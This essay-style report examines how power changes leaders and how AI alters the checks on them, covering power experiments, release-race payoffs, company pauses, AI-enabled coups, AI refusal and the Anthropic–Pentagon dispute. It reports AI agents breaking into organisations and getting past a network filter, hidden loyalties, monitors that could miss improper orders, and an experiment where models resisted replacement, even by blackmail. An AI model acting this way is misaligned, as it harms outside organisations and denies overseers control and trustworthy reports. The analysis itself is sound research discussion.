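Leaders with three followers could tell themselves they were doing little harm, since a loss of 60 points was only 20 per follower. Bendahan and colleagues compare this to stealing public money, where each taxpayer loses very little. The head of an AI company who releases a risky model is in a similar position, because the added danger to any one person may be tiny while the total is large.

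Giurge and colleagues also found that power over more people may affect moral reasoning. After learning their role but before dividing the money, leaders answered questions about three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. Those with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good, scoring about 7 percentage points lower on a measure that averaged 39. If the result holds up, a leader could get good marks in an ethics course and then reason less well about moral questions once she has a large staff.

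### Whether good character protects a leader

The second Swiss experiment was closer to the situation of a leader who has passed vetting. Several weeks before the experiment, 168 future leaders completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. On the day of the experiment, before anyone knew who would lead, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose taking money from followers, and the researchers told everyone this result.

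Each leader then made 15 decisions. For 96 of them, power stayed the same throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, received two more followers after the fifth decision and, after the tenth, the option to take 150 points. Most leaders in both groups had said that a responsible leader would not take from followers. Among those who had said this, 47% of the leaders whose power stayed the same kept to their own standard throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

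Leaders who scored higher on honesty took less at the start. But the researchers found no sign that honesty slowed the rise in selfish choices as a leader's power grew, and they concluded that it "did not shield leaders". Vetting for honesty could still help, because if power pushes everyone in the same direction by a similar amount, an honest leader who starts lower may still end up lower. With only 72 leaders in the group that gained power, the experiment could also have missed a modest protective effect. However, candidates for a powerful job would have a reason to fake their honesty scores, which these students did not.

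*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) gives character a larger role. It looked at moral identity, roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers argue that feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral issues and those with a weak one less alert.

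If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power improves good leaders and worsens bad ones, so choosing the right person matters more as a post becomes more powerful. If the Swiss study is right and power makes nearly everyone more selfish, vetting can only select someone who starts out less selfish. Both could be right, because the studies measured different traits, and DeCelles's team studied the feeling of power, whereas the Swiss leaders controlled real payments.

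The appointment itself might also make a test for dark traits out of date. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which researchers told 206 people that they had earned the best leadership score. They told half that they would be the boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally. The researchers concluded that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic. An examiner who measured narcissism before the appointment would miss any such increase.

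### How well the laboratory results hold up

In many studies of power, researchers ask participants to remember a time when they had power, or assign them the title of manager, and then measure how they behave, all without giving them any actual power. Participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies. In the first two, the usual methods did not reliably make people feel more powerful, so those studies could show little about the effects of feeling powerful.

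Direct repetitions of experiments on power have had mixed results. Mayiwar and Lai's *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated a 2009 experiment with 295 people instead of the original 113. It only partly reproduced one of the original effects and did not reproduce another. Members of the original team replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new data largely supported them and that an unreliable measure had weakened one result. A better-known claim, that standing in an expansive "power pose" changes people's hormones and appetite for risk, did worse. A large 2015 study, listed in a reading list from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports in its title no effect on either.

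The field's evidence as a whole is stronger than these failures suggest. Researchers who pooled 132 samples found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status (the respect a person receives) is associated with less. That could matter for AI leaders, who may have great power without much respect, or the reverse. But pooling cannot correct weak methods, and nearly all the experiments gave ordinary people power for only a few minutes or hours. They give reason to doubt that a leader will stay as he was when he passed vetting, but they cannot predict how much a particular head of government will change in eight years.

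### Would secure power make a ruler better?

In 2026, Seth Herd and a writer using the name cousin_it debated a hypothetical case in which one person commands an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. No laboratory could reproduce this case. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them in response to each other, and published on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, when both were content to stop.

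Herd argues that Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt confuses the effects of power with the effects of competing for it. Past rulers risked death and torture if they lost their thrones, so they were ruthless towards rivals. They took their subjects' land and labour because they needed both. They were also badly informed. One of Herd's examples is a Soviet regional party chief who promised to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed.

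A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and he could learn the truth by asking. Herd believes that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that someone with more goodwill would behave better once he was secure and become a better person over decades of reflection and criticism. Herd expects good or very good outcomes 90–99% of the time. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control, and says he is very uncertain.

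cousin_it expects rule by one person or a few to go badly. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. His character was the same in both places, so cousin_it puts the difference down to how much more power he had over the Congolese. Herd's answer is that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone. But cousin_it points out that being unnecessary did not protect Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. A ruler might also impose his ideology on everyone, or prefer creatures of his own design to human beings. And he would probably refuse an AI that questioned him, since rulers have always liked yes-men.

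One commenter objected that comfort breeds complacency, because moral progress often comes from hardship and unpleasant emotions, which a ruler could avoid forever. They compared him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and whose mind never matures unless he asks for that too. The commenter also argued that the AI's framing would steer the ruler. One AI might point out contradictions in his beliefs and help him resolve them, while another might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian. Herd replied that the ruler does not have to improve, because if he cares even slightly more about people's wellbeing than about their suffering, he only has to tell the AI to make their lives better.

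Several of Herd's premises are empirical, and nobody has tested them in anything like these conditions. They include the claims that security makes people kinder, that this effect outweighs whatever the struggle for power did to them first, and that a ruler would seek criticism. He also assumes that a superintelligence would not flatter its owner unless asked. Researchers could test the first claim on a small scale, for example by following officials before and after they gain jobs for life.

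The existing experiments have mixed results. Followers could not punish or identify the Swiss leaders, yet many of the leaders still took the money. But these leaders were students who could use the money, while Herd's ruler would already have everything. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power lie more to promote themselves, which fits Herd's view that insecurity also does harm. None of the rulers in cousin_it's historical cases was as safe or as rich as the one Herd describes, which weakens those cases as evidence.

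Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built an AI capable of taking over the world, or that such an AI followed human values instead of one owner's orders. Herd does not recommend giving one person control of the world, but thinks one ruler would be less dangerous than many people who each had such an AI, because one of them would eventually use it. cousin_it thinks defences would improve along with weapons. The dispute is also partly moral, since people might reasonably object to living well only for as long as a ruler wished it, even if he treated everyone well.

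### A conscientious leader with a rival

Herd and cousin_it largely agree about competition. Herd thinks it makes people worse, and cousin_it expects rulers who spend resources on ordinary people to lose to rulers who do not. Today's AI leaders have many rivals, so the effects of competition matter sooner than the psychology of an all-powerful ruler.

Suppose two companies have each finished a new model and can either release it now or wait three months for more safety tests. If both make the same choice, each earns 10. If only one releases early, it earns 16 and the other earns 2. One early release causes an expected harm to the public of 12. Two cause 16, since the second adds less danger once the first is already out. The leader of one company is conscientious and counts a unit of harm to the public as heavily as a unit of her company's profit. Her payoffs, with all the figures invented,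 are:

| | Her rival waits | Her rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 10 − 0 = 10 | 2 − 12 = −10 |
| She releases early | 16 − 12 = 4 | 10 − 16 = −6 |

A conscientious leader prefers to wait if her rival waits. If he releases early, she prefers to release early too, because her company would lose 8 by waiting and prevent only 4 of harm. A leader who cared only about profit would release early whatever his rival did. So once the rival has released early, the conscientious leader and the profit-driven one make the same choice, and an observer cannot tell them apart.

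Usually she has to guess what her rival will do. If q is the probability that he waits, she should wait when

10q − 10(1 − q) > 4q − 6(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 0.4. She can therefore have considerable doubts about a single rival and still wait. But suppose she has five rivals, each 80% likely to wait, and one early release by any of them puts her in the right-hand column. The chance that all five wait is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so she releases early even though every one of them would probably have waited.

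The leader also has to estimate the harm and her rivals' intentions herself. Her company makes more money if she concludes that the danger is small and the rivals are reckless, so even a conscientious leader may come to believe both without noticing that the money influenced her.

### The pledges and pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month. The leader in the example, who holds back only if her rivals do, reasons similarly. Amodei ran Anthropic when it made the promise and when it dropped it, so a change of leader cannot explain the decision. Competition probably does, but Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, so the condition would also suit a leader who simply wanted to carry on.

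Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, though he noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

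Anthropic took only one of Amodei's three steps alone, the one that least required it to slow down. A cynic could say that it gave up little, but a conscientious leader would also choose that step if she could not risk slowing down alone and wanted her rivals to be able to check her promises. Altman's response suggests that one company's public commitment can make it easier for a competitor to do the same, or more embarrassing not to.

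The companies also paused some of their work that summer and autumn, mostly after something had gone wrong:

- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Both decisions came after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face.
- On 31 August Anthropic said that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.
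- By 25 September OpenAI had paused training and other work with its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, the trigger was an agent that had got past a network filter during training five days before. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

These pauses are weak evidence of good character. They delayed work, and leaders who cared only about speed might have resisted them, but a selfish, prudent chief executive would also stop work after a public break-in, to avoid lawsuits and new laws. Suppose that half of leaders are conscientious and half are merely prudent, and that 95% of the conscientious ones and 80% of the prudent ones would pause after such an incident. Then seeing a leader pause raises the probability that they are conscientious only from 50% to 54%.

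A costly pause that nobody demanded would be stronger evidence that a leader is conscientious. If 40% of conscientious leaders and 10% of prudent ones would pause this way, seeing a leader do so should raise the probability that he or she is conscientious from 50% to 80%. The closest example is Amodei's six-week delay in November, which he said no incident had prompted. But he announced it in an essay that was bound to attract attention, after months of public argument about slowing down, so he could also expect some credit for it.

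Incidents and publicity did at least change what the companies did, but the pauses came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. If the first serious accident is a catastrophe, becoming careful afterwards will be too late. Publicity also depends on someone finding out, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

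### Planning for leaders who change

If power changes people, vetting has to continue after the appointment. Suppose a perfect test removes every dangerous candidate, but each year 1% of harmless leaders become dangerous. After eight years with no further testing, the chance that a given leader is dangerous is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If a yearly review catches half of the dangerous leaders and the board replaces them with harmless ones, the share of dangerous leaders stays at about 1% just after each review. These rates are invented, but the example shows how repeating an unreliable test can protect better than using a perfect one once.

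A yearly check, like the one British banks make on some of their staff, may be too infrequent for AI leaders. The rise in the Swiss leaders' selfish choices was clearest when they gained a new option, so it would be sensible to review a leader whenever she gains new authority, such as control of a much more capable model or enough votes to choose the board. The reviewers could compare her recent decisions with the standards she set for herself beforehand. They could also ask people who have brought her bad news how she treated them.

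A fixed term limits how long an undetected change in a leader can do damage, and it removes the leader without anyone having to prove misconduct. But the company loses experience, and a leader in her last year may rush a release to get the credit. A leader who expects prosecution or ruin after leaving also has a strong reason to stay, and Herd blames this kind of insecurity for much of history's cruelty. Fixed terms would therefore work better if leaders who had broken no law could expect a safe and comfortable life afterwards. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore any term limit that the law does not impose.

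Reviews and fixed terms do not remove the pressure from rivals, since a new leader would face the same payoffs as the old one. An agreement between companies could change those payoffs. In the two-company example, suppose a company that releases early must compensate one that waits. A payment above 4 is enough to make the conscientious leader wait whatever her rival does, but it must exceed 8 to do the same for a leader who cares only about profit. Good character and agreements therefore support each other, because a smaller payment is enough to restrain people who already care about the harm.

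A government could fine early releases, or large customers could refuse to buy models that had skipped the agreed tests, so companies would not have to pay each other directly. Each company could also promise to wait only while the others do. Someone would then have to be able to detect whether a rival had secretly carried on, and Amodei's embedded evaluators might do this if the companies could not choose or dismiss them.

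Competition law could be an obstacle, since rivals that jointly delay their products may look like a cartel. A government could solve this by approving a narrow agreement on safety tests or by requiring the delay. It would also have to deal with companies that refuse to join, including foreign ones. In the five-rival example, a rule binding four rivals would leave the conscientious leader uncertain about only one, and she would wait if that one were 80% likely to wait.

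## How AI changes what a leader can do without other people

Besides rivals and regulators, a leader's own organisation is a restraint, because a leader needs other people to carry out orders and some of them may refuse. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to act on that scale has to convince many people that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove that need.

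### When people refused

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. They ordered the Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin and other opponents of the coup were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed, as MacAskill and Davidson (2026) recall in *The importance of AI character*. Their refusal was probably not the only cause, since thousands of civilians had surrounded the building and the plotters hesitated. But without troops willing to attack, the plotters had no quick way to win.

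Two years earlier, a general's refusal failed to stop a crackdown in Beijing. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against protesters in the capital. His superiors replaced him, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. Xu refused almost alone. The officers below him obeyed his replacement, and his troops entered the city and took part in the killings of early June.

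Even an unsuccessful refusal can warn the public. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third most senior official in the Justice Department carried out the order. But the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and within ten months Nixon had resigned.

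Replacing officials with copies of one AI model can make it more likely that an illegal order is carried out. Suppose a leader needs 20 officials to carry out such an order, one refusal is enough to stop it, and each official has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of a single AI model replace all 20, and the model also has a 10% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all decide alike, so the chance that none refuses rises to about 90%. The 12% figure is too low because real officials influence one another, but any 20 people would still differ more than 20 copies of one model.

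### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson and colleagues use the term "AI-enabled coup" for a seizure of power by one person or a small group relying on AI instead of human supporters. Such a coup is still hypothetical, but they identify three factors that would make it more likely.

Even if nobody plans a coup, an institution could end up with an AI workforce that is loyal to its leaders. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would slow the work down. The company ends up with AI engineers that will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal. A war or a pandemic would make such decisions easier, because a government could introduce loyal systems under emergency powers with little scrutiny.

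A second risk is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the public but secretly serves one person. Davidson and colleagues think that executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to arrange this, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. Since each generation of AI helps to develop the next, a hidden loyalty could pass into systems that the company later sells to a government. Detection methods may improve, but outside auditors will struggle if the company has much better AI than they do.

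The third is exclusive access, where a few people control far more capable AI than anyone else has. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive could also demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that it would make him more productive. The gap could widen quickly if AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI research is fully automated. In that case, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have an enormous advantage.

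Davidson and colleagues concede that some trends make exclusive access less likely. In a dataset of the most expensive AI models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020, and more than 20 appear after that. Smaller companies can also often match a leading model a year or two later at much lower cost. Hadshar adds that strong commercial competition could give many people access to capable AI. Exclusive access is therefore far from certain, but if it did arise, outsiders would find it much harder to detect hidden loyalties.

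### Who might act, and what could stop them

Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, because they already have authority over the systems involved. They do not estimate how many of these people would want to, but they suspect that many would be opportunists, who would begin with modest aims and go further only if an easy chance appeared. Vetting an opportunist before he took office would not uncover a plan, because he would not have one yet.

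The proposed remedies begin with rules about what AI may do. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or create hidden loyalties. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and government AI should not serve a party's interests.

Companies would then need technical means to enforce the rules. Their security would have to protect against their own chief executives as well as foreign spies. Independent auditors would need to see how the company had trained a model to check it for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams with access to the training data found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only question the model did not.

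Davidson and colleagues also want to spread power among more people. They recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not affect every system. They also want companies to tell outsiders how capable their internal models are and to share the strongest ones with auditors and legislators. Sharing these models is risky, since they may also help with hacking or weapons design, and every additional user might misuse or leak them.

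A determined leader could remove many of these protections, as Davidson and colleagues admit. They answer that removing some would require another party's consent, since a government cannot, for example, rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Removing others would harm powerful people, who would resist. And protections that would fail against a determined attack can still keep an opportunist from being tempted. Davidson and colleagues also argue that everyone has reason to support limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That argument will not persuade a leader who is confident that he will be in that position.

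### How much work AI already leads

The best public figures on AI replacing research staff come from Anthropic. On 17 September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where no human is involved. "Leads" means level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

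Anthropic rated itself using internal records such as staff messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It has also said that its own models made the ratings. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured.

The figures also describe tasks, not jobs, and people easily confuse the two. Over the summer, a popular post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the number to a report that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The engineers may still work there but do different work.

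Some outside evidence suggests that the change is real. METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic, estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own research probably explained most of the acceleration. But faster progress does not necessarily mean that a leader needs fewer people, since a company could double its speed without dismissing anyone.

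A more useful measure of a leader's independence would be how many people must agree before the company can train, alter or release a model. At level 4, a supervisor who dislikes an instruction can still refuse to pass it on. But people cannot watch 30,000 agents closely, so Anthropic uses other software to do it. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human.

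Automated monitoring may catch more misbehaviour than tired people would. But an employee who reads a colleague's work can also notice that the boss has asked for something wrong. Anthropic's figures don't show whether its monitors would stop an agent that was obeying an improper order from an executive. Whoever sets the monitors' rules also decides which cases the staff see.

### Building refusal into AI

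If AI replaces people who might refuse a leader's orders, developers could train the AI to refuse such orders. MacAskill and Davidson use "AI character" to mean an AI system's stable dispositions, such as how honest it is and what it will refuse to do. They argue that AI systems will sometimes face choices like the Alpha Group's, and that the character developers gave these systems will partly determine what they do.

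Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is using a fair process or relying on fraud and coercion, is still accountable to courts, elections and a free press, and is acting openly. Helping with the most extreme attempts is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

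The constitution also limits how Claude may resist. Claude can decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie to the people who oversee it, sabotage their work or try to stop them from correcting it. The constitution covers the models Anthropic offers to the public. Anthropic says it trains some specialised models differently, and a government could be the customer for one of those.

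OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, deals with seizures of power less directly. In the 2025 version, OpenAI rules out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulating people, or eroding their participation in civic life. It also ranks its own rules above instructions from business customers and users. This ranking restrains customers more clearly than it restrains OpenAI, because OpenAI writes the highest-ranked rules.

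Requiring an AI system to obey the law may not be enough. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI system to create a new regiment of AI systems that are loyal to him alone and willing to break the law. A system that obeys the law itself might still comply if its developers never told it not to create systems that break it.

In the example of the 20 officials, the chance that nobody refuses the illegal order depends heavily on the AI's character. The table gives that chance when copies of one model replace some or all of the officials.

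| Officials who remain | The AI never refuses | It has a 10% chance of refusing | It has a 99% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 59% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 1% |

A reliable AI could therefore be a stronger check than the people it replaced. But the last column applies only if the leader cannot retrain the model, swap it for another or trick it. A leader who splits a plan into harmless-looking tasks may never give the AI a reason to refuse.

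MacAskill and Davidson consider the broader objection that AI companies have little real choice about their models' character. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so a company whose models often refuse will lose business to one whose models don't. They reply that this pressure is weakest where refusal matters most. Constitutional crises are rare, so a company would lose almost no sales if its model refused to help with a coup. Early choices may also shape what the public expects. People might be appalled if a company removed ethical limits they were used to, but see nothing wrong with the lack of limits if they were used to AI as a mere tool.

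The reply is convincing about ordinary customers, who will never ask for help with a coup, but less convincing about armed forces, which may object to any model that could refuse an order. Rare crises are also hard to rehearse, so a company might not find out that its model fails in a crisis until a real one happens.

### An experiment with virtuous and subordinate AI

An AI system with values firm enough to refuse a tyrant might also resist people who have the right to control it. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* by training several openly available models on three sets of principles. The "virtuous" set, based on Aristotle's ethics, encourages honesty, justice and the pursuit of excellence, as well as autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The "subordinate" set, based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, trains a model to accept its place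 and obey human authority. The "generic" set trains a model to be helpful and harmless.

The researchers used a method called constitutional AI. A model answers a request, then a model given the chosen principles criticises and rewrites the answer. They train their model on the rewritten answers so that it follows the principles more closely.

They then tested the models for existential risk and ordinary misuse. To measure existential risk, they questioned the models on 779 statements, some expressing a desire for power or for freedom from monitoring. They also ran 50 conversations in which someone pressed a model to give up some of its control, and 240 office scenarios in which a model learned from staff emails that, for example, its organisation planned to replace it. To measure misuse, they made harmful requests, such as asking for help with weapons or harassment.

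The virtuous models endorsed the most statements that would be worrying from a very powerful AI, and the subordinate models endorsed the fewest. The virtuous models also resisted more than the subordinate ones in the conversations and office scenarios. But the subordinate models were the most willing to help with harmful requests. Training a generic model further on virtuous answers made it endorse more of the worrying statements and left it about as safe against misuse. Training it further on subordinate answers made it endorse fewer of those statements but left it less safe against misuse.

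For anyone worried about leaders, a subordinate AI presents a trade-off, because it is less likely to seek power for itself but more likely to help a person who does. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that very capable virtuous systems would probably refuse to serve a malicious official, though they have not tested this directly.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment supports. The researchers measured dispositions that could be dangerous in a very powerful AI, but they say such an AI might still let humans flourish. In the office scenarios, they counted a model as resisting whether it resorted to blackmail or only asked its managers to reconsider, which a good employee might do. The virtuous principles also called for autonomy and self-worth, so it is not very surprising that models trained on them valued their independence.

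A developer could try to combine honesty and justice with acceptance of human oversight. Anthropic tries to do this in its constitution by asking Claude to be virtuous and not to undermine the people who oversee it. Del Pinal and colleagues think their findings are relevant to that document, but none of their three sets of principles includes this combination.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

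The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over "any lawful purpose" became a legal test of whether a supplier may limit what a government does with AI. Both sides had a lot to lose. Anthropic was one of four American companies that won contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and Claude was already in use on classified networks. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera, cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

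Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic gave a different reason for each of the two exceptions it wanted. It said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. Anthropic is well placed to know its own product's defects, but an AI company has no special authority on the second claim, which is moral and legal. Still, many surveillance laws date from a time when officials needed people to read whatever they collected, so AI could make lawful surveillance far more extensive than legislators expected.

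The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse. It had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people would die if the model refused in the middle of an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They could also argue that voters can remove a president, while hardly anyone outside Anthropic can remove its executives.

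The government took its business elsewhere, and in March it also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it stop military contractors from using Claude. Anthropic sued over both designations, with opposite results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). According to the headline of Fortune's *Judge* (2026), the Pentagon had punished the company for "arrogance". Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but it may not use its wider powers to punish a company for refusing, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

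On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this second law required only a reasonable belief that Claude posed a risk, whatever Anthropic's intentions. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. The majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals. In October the company asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). The designation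 still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI character to act as a check. A model must be able to refuse if it is to be useful against an illegal order, and the court accepted that ability as evidence of a security risk. The case also weakens one of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose, terms of service, which they hoped would bind governments because a government cannot change them alone. The Pentagon did not need to change Anthropic's terms, because by 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI in classified systems.

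Anthropic's refusal, like Xu's, stopped nothing once others were willing to take its place. But the company suffered much less than Xu for refusing. It says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November.

To reduce this kind of conflict, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that companies settle in advance, with help from both political parties, exactly when a military model would refuse, and let the public test the rules. Commanders would then know before an operation what the model would not do, so they would be less likely to face a surprise refusal in battle. This would not resolve the objection that a private supplier should have no veto at all. If Congress wrote the limits into law, they would bind every supplier and have the authority of elected representatives behind them.

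### Whose character matters

An AI system that refuses orders takes some power away from the leader and gives it to whoever wrote its rules. Let r be the share of critical decisions in which the AI's rules, and not the leader's orders, settle what happens. Let l be the chance that the leader would order something disastrous, and d the chance that the designers' rules would lead to disaster, for instance because the AI refuses to help defend a country that is under attack. The chance that a critical decision goes disastrously wrong is then

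(1 − r)l + rd

Suppose l is 4% and d is 2%. With an obedient AI (r = 0.1), the total risk is 3.8%. Better vetting that halved l would cut it to 2.0%, while halving d would cut it only to 3.7%. With an AI that often refuses (r = 0.9), the total risk is 2.2%. Halving l would then cut it only to 2.0%, while halving d would cut it to 1.3%. So as an AI refuses more often, the total risk depends less on the leader's character and more on that of the AI's designers.

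The designers are a small group too. Del Pinal and colleagues credit Anthropic's constitution to five authors, who presumably had help from colleagues. A vetting scheme limited to chief executives and ministers would miss such authors, who may one day influence millions of decisions. A sincere moral mistake by one of them could end up in every copy of a model.

The head of an AI company may be both leader and designer, because he can approve the model's rules and also order a version without them. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI already trains some research models not to refuse even unsafe requests. If a chief executive can use such a model alone and unmonitored, r is close to zero for him, regardless of the company's published rules.

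## AI as a leader's adviser and tutor

A chief executive who can give a model orders can also ask it what he should do, and leaders have begun asking AI for advice. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite.

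An AI adviser can give a leader facts and forecasts, such as how often a new model misbehaved in tests or how likely a rival is to release first. It can also question her reasoning or recommend a moral verdict, for example that she should delay the release. She can check facts against the record and forecasts against later events, and she can ignore a bad question. But no later event proves a moral verdict right, so she has to judge the reasoning behind it herself.

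### An adviser that applies the leader's own values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where a bin's contents end up. Savulescu and Persson had earlier argued for using drugs to improve people's morals. The artificial adviser would instead handle tasks the brain does badly, without altering the brain.

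The artificial adviser is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no personal stake or passions, and is always consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, but the artificial adviser starts from each user's values. It asks the user what she thinks is right in various cases, works out rules from her answers, gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they fit those rules. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

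One of their examples is the military quarantines that governments imposed in the 1990s during outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India. Nobody imposed such quarantines for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, although those diseases harmed far more people. A sudden outbreak frightens politicians more than a familiar disease does. An AI adviser could compare how much harm each disease does and identify the effective policy that interferes least with liberty.

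An adviser of this kind would serve a psychopath's values as efficiently as anyone else's. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts install basic filters so that the system gives no advice on acts such as killing or stealing. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified. That matters little to someone choosing a restaurant, but a head of government or a military commander faces such cases as part of the job. A filter that allowed advice about war would require the experts to agree on when killing is justified.

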